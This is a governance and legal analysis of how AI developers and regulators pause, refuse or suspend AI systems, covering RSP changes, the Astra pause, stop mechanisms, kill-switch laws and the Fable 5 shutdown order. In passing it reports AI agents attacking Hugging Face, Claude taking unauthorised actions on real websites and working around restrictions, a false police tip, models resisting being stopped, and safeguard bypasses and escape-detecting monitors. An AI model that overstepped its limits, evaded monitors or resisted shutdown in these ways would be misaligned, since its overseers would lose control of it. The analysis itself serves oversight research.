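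Anthropic's 2024 policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, points out that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard. An executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

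In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore publishes recommendations for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If it is in the lead, it will delay a highly capable model as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

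This reasoning has some force, because a pause by one company does not remove the risk from the others. But if every company reasons this way, none of them will pause. The promise also lapses in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not give outsiders a commitment to hold it to.

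### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to offer it to the public. Instead it gave about fifty organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

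Anthropic refused most buyers access to the system but released it to a few. The decision fell outside the company's formal thresholds, which cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. No threshold required Anthropic to restrict access, and the company could have reversed the decision without breaking its policy.

The public got a related model two months later. According to Perez, Anthropic split its next release in two. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 was the same model with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, three days before the government order that led it to withdraw both versions. The refusal had therefore applied to a set of dangerous abilities more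 than to the model itself, and it lasted only until Anthropic thought it could separate those abilities from the model.

### OpenAI's pause on Astra

OpenAI's framework, unlike Anthropic's, has a threshold for cyberattacks. On August 7, 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level, as Axios first reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

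OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes what the company had stopped. In July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI halted the use of its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each task before letting it resume. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. At publication, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many tasks involving Astra.

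OpenAI set conditions for resuming work. Tasks involving Astra had to move to research environments with stronger isolation from the internet and from other systems, and safety research moved first. Automated monitors had to run whenever Astra used tools. Staff were expected to pause the activity if a monitor raised an alarm about a critical security boundary and they could not show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. For the largest training run, the company wanted "more evidence of alignment" (that the model behaves as intended), but did not say how much would be enough.

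Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads its finding about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had determined that Astra was a Critical risk, and that its framework then committed it to pausing development. OpenAI itself said that Astra "may" meet the threshold, and some training and testing of the model continued under the new controls. A strict reader would have expected all training and testing to stop. OpenAI could answer that it acted before the evidence was conclusive, as one would want a company in its position to do.

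OpenAI paused Astra's release without abandoning the model, and had said from early on that it would eventually release it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On September 1 it announced limits on access to the model's advanced hacking abilities (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). Two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. On September 9 it added a caution to the card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

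In August, Anthropic thought its most capable models did not require a pause if the safeguards in its latest risk report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September 1, it too had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported.

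Anthropic went further in November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Separately, it held back some releases until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic therefore delayed work much as OpenAI had, although its written promise was weaker. This suggests that the wording of a framework is a poor guide to what a company will do, at least while delays last only weeks.

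### What makes a refusal hold

Someone must have the authority to refuse a system, and it helps if that person does not gain from approving it. Groot Wassink could end Smart Check and had to answer to the city council for the decision. A federal chief AI officer has to both promote and police the agency's use of AI. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, have to approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors create anyway. OpenAI's August account does not identify who decided to pause or who could decide to resume.

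Criteria are most useful if the company fixes them before it knows the result. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to do this. The company considers the threshold met if, among other things, it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. It revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR, an outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

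On November 10, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock market filing, which based this on what Anthropic expected from future models rather than on current ones. Under the 2026 policy, crossing the threshold leads to more reporting and, if the public version of a risk report leaves out important information, to an outside review. It does not by itself require a halt. The duty to delay depends on the conditions about competitors, and a clear lead is hard to establish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the essay announcing the six-week delay that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

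A written record lets outsiders check what happened. A State Department spokesperson told FedScoop that the department had decommissioned none of its AI uses, but its published inventory listed a high-impact pilot as retired. The record also has to show reversals, because an agency can undo a refusal just by relabeling the system.

Anthropic lists every version of its policy online (version 3.4 was still the latest on December 2, 2026), so its retreat from the pause commitment was public. But publication did not prevent the retreat, because the company's own board can approve a new policy after consulting the trust.

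Amodei now wants part of the decision to be made outside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for laws that would slow it down. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he suggested Congress let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. A company could not then cancel the pause by rewriting its own policy.

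## Suspending a system in operation

Unlike a refusal, which leaves everyone where they were, a suspension interrupts work already under way, perhaps while patients are waiting or a payment is in transit. Whoever halts a running system must prevent further harm and keep the interruption itself from causing harm, and cutting the power often fails to do either.

### Immediate and controlled stops

IEC 60204-1, an international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. According to *Stop Categories*, a page by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, a category 0 stop removes the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest in a controlled way but leaves the power on.

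A moving robot arm needs power to steer. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path. The company still uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or a safety-related part of the control system has a fault, because a controlled stop requires a working controller. Engineers may use category 2 only to change a machine's operating mode, not in an emergency, according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor.

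AI systems have rough equivalents of these categories. Cutting the power to a server, or killing the program that runs on it, resembles category 0. Blocking new tasks, dealing with the open ones and then ending the program resembles category 1. Pausing an agent while it keeps its passwords and open connections resembles category 2, and it too suits maintenance better than an emergency.

A controlled stop takes longer than an immediate one, so the right choice depends on what the system is doing. If an agent is deleting patient records, someone should cut it off at once and repair the damage afterwards. If a triage tool's scores are slightly off, the nurses have time to take over patient by patient.

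Engineers at chemical plants decide in advance which state of the plant is safe, and an automatic system moves the plant into that state when a measurement crosses a set limit. Perez notes that they commonly arrange the equipment so that losing power or a signal has the same effect. A power cut is harmless only because the engineers designed the valves to end up in the right position. Many AI agents in use have no comparable safeguard, and when the power fails they stop wherever they are in a task.

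### What a safe state requires

The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can halt "in a safe state" but does not define the term. Perez found no law or standard on AI that sets out the order in which to carry out a stop. An operator can check for a safe state by asking whether four conditions hold:

- The system cannot start any new action.
- Somebody has accounted for every action it had already begun, and has finished, cancelled or taken over each one that could do harm.
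- The people who relied on the system have another way to get what they need.
- Its logs survive in a place where the system cannot alter them.

The last condition prevents no harm directly, but without the logs nobody can be sure of having met the second.

The safe state depends on how the system is used. A chatbot that recommends films is safe to stop at almost any time. A self-driving car is safe to stop at the side of the road but not on a railway crossing. The provider can design the triage tool's off-switch, but the hospital is usually needed to work out what has to happen in the waiting room when the tool is off.

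### Where an agent can be halted

The model inside an agent only produces output, such as a request to send an email. A separate program, which is ordinary software and holds the necessary passwords, carries the request out. The two often run on servers that belong to different companies. An agent can therefore be halted in several places, and Perez distinguishes six:

| Place | What a halt there stops | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
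|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions it has already issued | Model provider |
| Access to tools and services | Actions through the blocked tool | The program, which may retry or find another tool | Deployer |
| The program's server | The program | A copy that someone starts elsewhere, and the model for its other users | Deployer or cloud company |
| The model's servers | All answers to requests | The program, with requests to its tools already sent | Model provider |
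| The processors | In principle, all computing on them | Chips already sold, because export controls cover buying them and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | All equipment at that site | Messages, orders and changes already made in other systems | Utility or data centre |

No halt in the table undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere. Halts lower in the table affect more people who have nothing to do with the problem. A deployer can block one agent's access to one tool, while a provider that shuts down the model's servers cuts off every customer on them. A power cut can also corrupt the logs that investigators need.

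Perez found no rule in force that addresses the servers, the processors or the power supply. Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews an authorisation. The system would then stop rather than keep running if nobody acted, but somebody would still have to judge whether to renew.

The list of six places is incomplete. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Blocking their access to that store might have disrupted their coordination while leaving each agent running.

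Some models have resisted being stopped, so the mechanism for suspending a system must be outside the model, where it does not depend on the model's cooperation. An administrator can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection regardless of what the model writes. Something other than the agent should also check that the person ordering the stop is authorized to do so, because an agent that judges this itself can be fooled.

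Even a separate safety layer can fail if attackers can reach it. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown.

An operator can also suspend one ability and leave the rest of the system running. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Claude stayed in service, and tests that did not need the live internet could continue. A partial halt is less disruptive than a full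 one, but it works only if the operator has correctly identified which ability is causing the harm.

### A purchasing agent stopped halfway

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to place its 200 weekly supply orders overnight. At 1:40 the agent reaches a supplier that has switched its catalogue from single items to boxes of 100, and it starts to order a hundred times too many gloves and syringes. At 2:40 the night manager notices the spending. The orders now stand as follows:

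| State of the order | Number | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the supplier | 90 | Some are far too large, and the bank will pay for all of them at 6:00 |
| Sent, with no reply yet | 6 | The supplier may accept them after the agent has stopped |
| Half done | 1 | The agent has cancelled the old insulin order but not placed the new one |
| Not begun | 103 | Supplies run short if nobody places them |

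If the manager cuts the power to the program's server, the agent places no more orders. But the six suppliers may still accept the orders they received, the bank still pays at 6:00, and nobody has ordered insulin. If the power cut corrupts the log, the staff may not know any of this. When someone restarts the program, it may start at the top of the list and repeat the orders it already placed.

The manager could instead block the agent's access to the ordering website. If the agent also has an email account, it may write to the suppliers directly. If the staff use the same login, the block also locks out the people who need to cancel the wrong orders.

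A controlled stop might go like this:

1. The manager removes the agent's permission to order, pay and send email, and leaves the staff's own accounts open.
2. A technician copies the log and the list of orders to a place the agent cannot reach.
3. The pharmacist orders insulin by phone, because a shortage could kill someone.
4. The manager asks the bank to hold the 6:00 payment.
5. Staff check the 96 orders that suppliers have accepted or may accept, and cancel the wrong ones.
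6. The technician ends the program and later confirms with the suppliers that no new orders have arrived.
7. In the morning, the purchasing office places the remaining orders by hand.

The first step takes a minute and prevents most of the further waste. The remaining steps, which bring the halted agent to a safe state, take hours and require the hospital to know beforehand which accounts the agent has and whom to call at the bank.

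The hospital could have made all this easier by delaying when an order becomes final. Perez proposes that the law require such a delay for certain actions, such as settling a bank transfer, permanently deleting a file or sending a message. If every unusually large order had been held for two hours, the manager could have cancelled the wrong ones at no cost. The rule would need exceptions, because delaying an urgent insulin order could do more harm than the error the delay is meant to prevent.

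### Duties to suspend

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system halt in a safe state. The provider must also describe these oversight measures in its technical documentation and instructions for use. A recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duty, adds that the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override.

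Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend its use of a system when it has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which is the national regulator, without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The sentence on serious incidents does not repeat the duty to suspend, but such an incident will usually give the deployer reason to suspect a risk.

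Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed most duties concerning high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponed duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, education and emergency triage. For systems built into products already covered by certain EU safety laws, they will apply from August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

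The delay was partly because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. So companies still have no official EU standard for what the stop button must do.

The amendment also lets the Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for some products if older safety law protects people equally well, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Those articles cover the stop button but not the deployer's duty to suspend.

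The AI Act's full high-risk rules will not apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment. Its list of provisions to carry over includes the part of the Act containing Article 14, so a factory robot with AI should get a stop button through machinery law. The list omits Article 26, so the owner's duty to suspend the robot may have no equivalent there.

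Laws in Vietnam, South Korea and China already contain duties to stop, which Perez reproduces in translation:

| Rule | Who must act | When | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 (in force March 2026) | Developers and providers | A serious incident occurs | Promptly repair, temporarily suspend or recall the system, and notify the authority |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 (2020) | Developers, users and providers of the technology | The head of a central government agency requests it to prevent imminent harm to life or body | Activate an "emergency shutdown", unless they have good cause not to |
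| China, generative AI measures, Article 14 (2023) | Providers | They discover illegal content | Stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the system and report to the authorities |
| China, measures on human-like interactive services, Article 24 (2026) | Providers | They discover a major security threat in the service | Limit functions or stop the service, and store the relevant records |

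Vietnam's law gives the deployer a smaller role than the EU's does. A Vietnamese hospital using an AI tool must record a serious incident, report it and help remedy it, but Article 12 does not oblige the hospital to switch the tool off. If the provider is slow to respond, the hospital can keep using a dangerous tool without breaching that article, unless the authorities require a suspension. Systems already running when the law took effect must comply by March 2027, or by September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance.

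Under the Korean duty, a company that receives a request must activate an emergency shutdown, but the government can only recommend that companies build one. A company that never built one could perhaps argue that it has good cause not to comply. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions the emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to build it.

China's 2023 measures are mainly about controlling information. They distinguish between stopping the generation of content and stopping its transmission, but the provider's duty arises when content is illegal, not from danger in general. The 2026 measures, which cover services that imitate human conversation and companionship, are the only ones of these rules that require a provider to keep records when it stops a service.

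None of the rules would clearly have helped with the purchasing agent. Ordering hospital supplies is probably not a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, no illegal content was involved, and nobody was in imminent danger until the agent cancelled the insulin.

### The kill functionality of trading algorithms

EU financial law addresses a similar problem more precisely. Since January 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel, as an emergency measure, any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues they connect to. Firms must also know which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order.

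The regulation also requires firms to prepare for a suspension. The firm's monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Compliance staff must always have access to the kill functionality or be able to reach someone who does. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading.

Unlike the AI Act's stop button, which halts the system, the kill functionality cancels orders the system has already sent. If a firm only switched off its algorithm, those orders would stay in the market and other traders could still accept them. The hospital had the same problem with its six unanswered orders. A comparable rule for purchasing agents would require the hospital to keep a current list of everything the agent had started and be able to cancel each item.

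Trading systems are easier to suspend than agents because exchanges accept standard electronic messages for cancelling an order, while an agent may deal with suppliers by email, web form and phone. Even in trading, the kill functionality cannot reverse a trade that has gone through.

### What delay costs

A simple formula shows why these preparations matter:

harm before a stop = harm per hour × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to take effect)

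Suppose the purchasing agent's mistakes cost €20,000 an hour. The manager needs an hour to notice them, another hour to reach the head of purchasing for permission, and 15 minutes to block the agent. The total is €20,000 × 2.25, or €45,000. The hospital could reduce this in several ways:

| Change | Detect | Decide | Take effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 min | 60 min | 15 min | €45,000 |
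| An instant off-switch | 60 min | 60 min | 0 min | €40,000 |
| An alert after 15 minutes | 15 min | 60 min | 15 min | €30,000 |
| A manager who needs no permission | 60 min | 6 min | 15 min | €27,000 |
| The alert and the manager | 15 min | 6 min | 15 min | €12,000 |

The off-switch prevents the least harm here, although it gets most of the attention in debates about AI. It matters even less when harm builds up slowly. If the triage tool misjudges one patient with sepsis a day and nurses take three weeks to notice the pattern, about 21 patients have come to harm before anyone considers stopping the tool. Comparing its scores with the final diagnoses every day would cut that to one or two.

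Even a few minutes' delay in stopping a faulty trading system can be expensive. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital flooded the market with unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute.

The formula assumes that harm accumulates steadily. It does not fit a car about to hit a trailer, because all the harm comes at once and only an automatic stop is fast enough. But for most systems, it suggests where to spend money first.

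An operator can detect problems sooner by setting a monitoring threshold in advance, such as spending at twice the usual rate for 15 minutes. A lower threshold triggers earlier but causes more false alarms, so it makes most sense where harm mounts quickly and stopping the system causes little disruption. People are poor at monitoring a process that rarely requires intervention, which is a reason to automate the monitoring.

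The monitor also has to look at more than one step at a time, because an agent can go wrong through a series of small steps that each seem reasonable. Perez cites an experiment by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori (2026) in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened.

Software can also make the decision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This reduces all three delays to almost nothing for the behaviour it recognises, but it does nothing about behaviour that its designers did not foresee. One of the actions that led Anthropic to suspend internet access in October was a false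 tip that Claude had submitted to a Philadelphia police website in July, which took two months to detect and report.

When a person decides whether to suspend a system, the operator can save time by authorizing someone who is always on duty to make that decision. The hospital could let the night manager halt any purchasing agent without asking permission, and promise not to punish a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. The operator can also set a time limit for the decision, as OpenAI did when it gave staff 30 minutes to show that a serious alarm about Astra was false.

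People with the authority to stop a system do not always use it. Airlines require pilots to abort a landing when the approach is unstable, but pilots abort only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. Drills can help by making a stop feel normal, as the campaign about stop buttons may have done for riders of the escalator near Boston.

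A drill also measures how long a halt takes to work. Microsoft's 2022 internal standard for AI requires teams to document how they would turn a feature off and how long the change would take to reach all endpoints. A hospital can measure this delay by blocking the agent on a quiet night and timing how long the last order takes to stop.

The formula leaves out harm that begins once the system is off. While the triage tool is down, somebody still has to decide who sees the doctor first. Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to maintain a minimum service during an AI outage, for example by keeping enough staff to triage patients or a way to authorise payments. Perez found no existing law that requires this.

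A manual fallback costs money, because nurses have to keep practising a task that software normally does. The hospital also needs paper forms, a current list of patients that does not depend on the tool, and enough staff on each shift. If the fallback is poor, the duty manager will hesitate to switch the tool off.

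## Who may order a stop, on what evidence, and when service may resume

A night manager who halts the hospital's own AI purchasing agent needs only the hospital's permission. Ordering a stop is harder for someone who does not run the system. A regulator may have to halt a product that millions of people use, on evidence that the provider disputes, and someone must later decide whether to turn it back on.

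### Six questions for any power to stop

Perez argues that a rule about stopping has to settle four questions, which the design of an off-switch leaves open:

- What can someone stop? It might be one function, one customer's access, or the model for everyone.
- Who may order it? Candidates include the staff on duty, the provider, a regulator and a court.
- What evidence is enough? A regulator could act on a suspicion, wait until testers reproduce the fault, or wait until it injures somebody.
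- Whose knowledge counts? The provider knows its model best but loses money when the model is off. Users, outside researchers and rivals may notice faults that the provider misses, and rivals have their own reasons to report them.

Two more questions arise once somebody uses the power: how the people it affects can appeal, and what ends the stop.

Deciding who may stop an escalator, and when, is simple. Anyone may press the button, the hazard is visible, and a sudden stop rarely hurts anyone. People who see an AI system cause harm often can't stop it. The provider can stop it but may not see the harm, and a regulator usually depends on others for evidence.

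A contract can settle some of this in advance. Lawyers interviewed by TechTarget say some customers already ask AI vendors for clauses resembling a kill switch. But a contract gives no power to anyone who isn't a party to it. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system and could need hours or days to reach the right people there and persuade them to act.

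### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of security defenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that the government knew the release date and did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

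On the evening of June 11, Amazon showed officials a report of its researchers bypassing some of those safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter himself, and officials also feared unauthorised Chinese access, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies also called officials.

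Officials spent hours early the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. It did not order a shutdown, but it took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the company shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this was apparently the first time the US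 government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

The stop reached much further than the written order because the company had no way to carry out a narrower stop. A regulator can limit a stop only if the provider has built the means for it, such as separate controls for each country, customer or function.

### What the bypass proved

Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

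Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the order looked "way out of line" with what Amazon had found. The researchers had asked the kind of question defenders ask when they want to repair their software. thezvi writes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that the supposed bypass amounted to asking the model to fix some code.

The government considered the danger more serious and the company uncooperative. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to repair it or pull the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

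Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He added that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such assessments. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, it is hard to see how CAISI's findings supported the order.

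Anthropic and the officials were partly answering different questions. Anthropic asked how much harm someone could do with what this particular gap in the safeguards let through, and the public evidence suggests very little. Officials seem to have asked what else might get through, given how good the underlying model was at hacking. A small gap in the safeguards of a very dangerous model can be more worrying than a large gap in those of a weak one. But a small gap justifies an emergency order only if it makes a larger one much more likely, and the government published no analysis of whether it did.

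### Whether the law allowed the order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a certain transaction. It had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. But the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

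Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal basis plausible but uncertain. Export law clearly fits a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. But the weights stay on the provider's servers when a customer uses the model online, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including people needed to repair the safeguards. Dangerous outputs might also count as controlled technology. Ordinary online use probably doesn't count as an export, and in January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access.

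*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, is more sceptical. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted every foreign national. It also named the models themselves, which weakens the theory about dangerous outputs. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology can count as an export, but only if a "release" reveals the technology, and a Fable 5 user sees only answers. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. But the same rules don't treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can reverse-engineer it.

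No court settled the question. Legion, a litigation technology company that used Anthropic's models, sued on June 23, as The Star reported in *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane. The export control statute exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A stop that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before a judge can rule on those arguments.

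Some critics accept that the government needs a power like this. thezvi thinks the White House must be able to order a model offline for a good reason, and should get some deference when it asserts an emergency. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The critics' main complaint is that one company received a secret order with no published standard. Members of Congress raised similar concerns with Kessler, who answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

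### The staged return

Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to detect the reported technique. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases and passed the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the result.

On June 26, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected US organisations. The newsletter item *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company, citing "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on security assessments. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Access through the large cloud companies followed.

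Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, quickly share information about serious bypasses, and contribute staff and computing power to joint research. These promises go well beyond repairing one gap. A company whose best product is offline is in a weak position to refuse such terms, and no law limited what the government could ask for.

The episode also affected other companies. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary. An executive order from early June had stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination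 of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. It would score how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The scale could give regulators a threshold for acting. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on added ability. The companies drafting the scale would be bound by the result, so a regulator would want its own experts to do the scoring.

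### Two attempts at a statute

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to build the means for a "full shutdown" before training a covered model. A full shutdown meant halting the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with some modified versions.

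The developer would also have had to write down when it would use this power and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off a customer's models. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they operated in high-risk settings. It would have covered a huge model that writes advertisements but not a small one that sorts emergency patients. Supporters could answer that the bill was aimed at catastrophes, which they expected to come from the most capable models.

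The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model after certain incidents, a power that SB 1047 did not give any official. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, published by Tom's Hardware, lists the incidents, which include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment of an ability from monitors, and loss of control.

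| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above thresholds of computing and training cost | Developers above thresholds that include $500 million a year in revenue from the technology |
| What they must be able to do | Halt training and all copies they control | Slow a model down, cut off users or shut it down fully |
| Who decides on a stop | The developer, or a court at the attorney general's request | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
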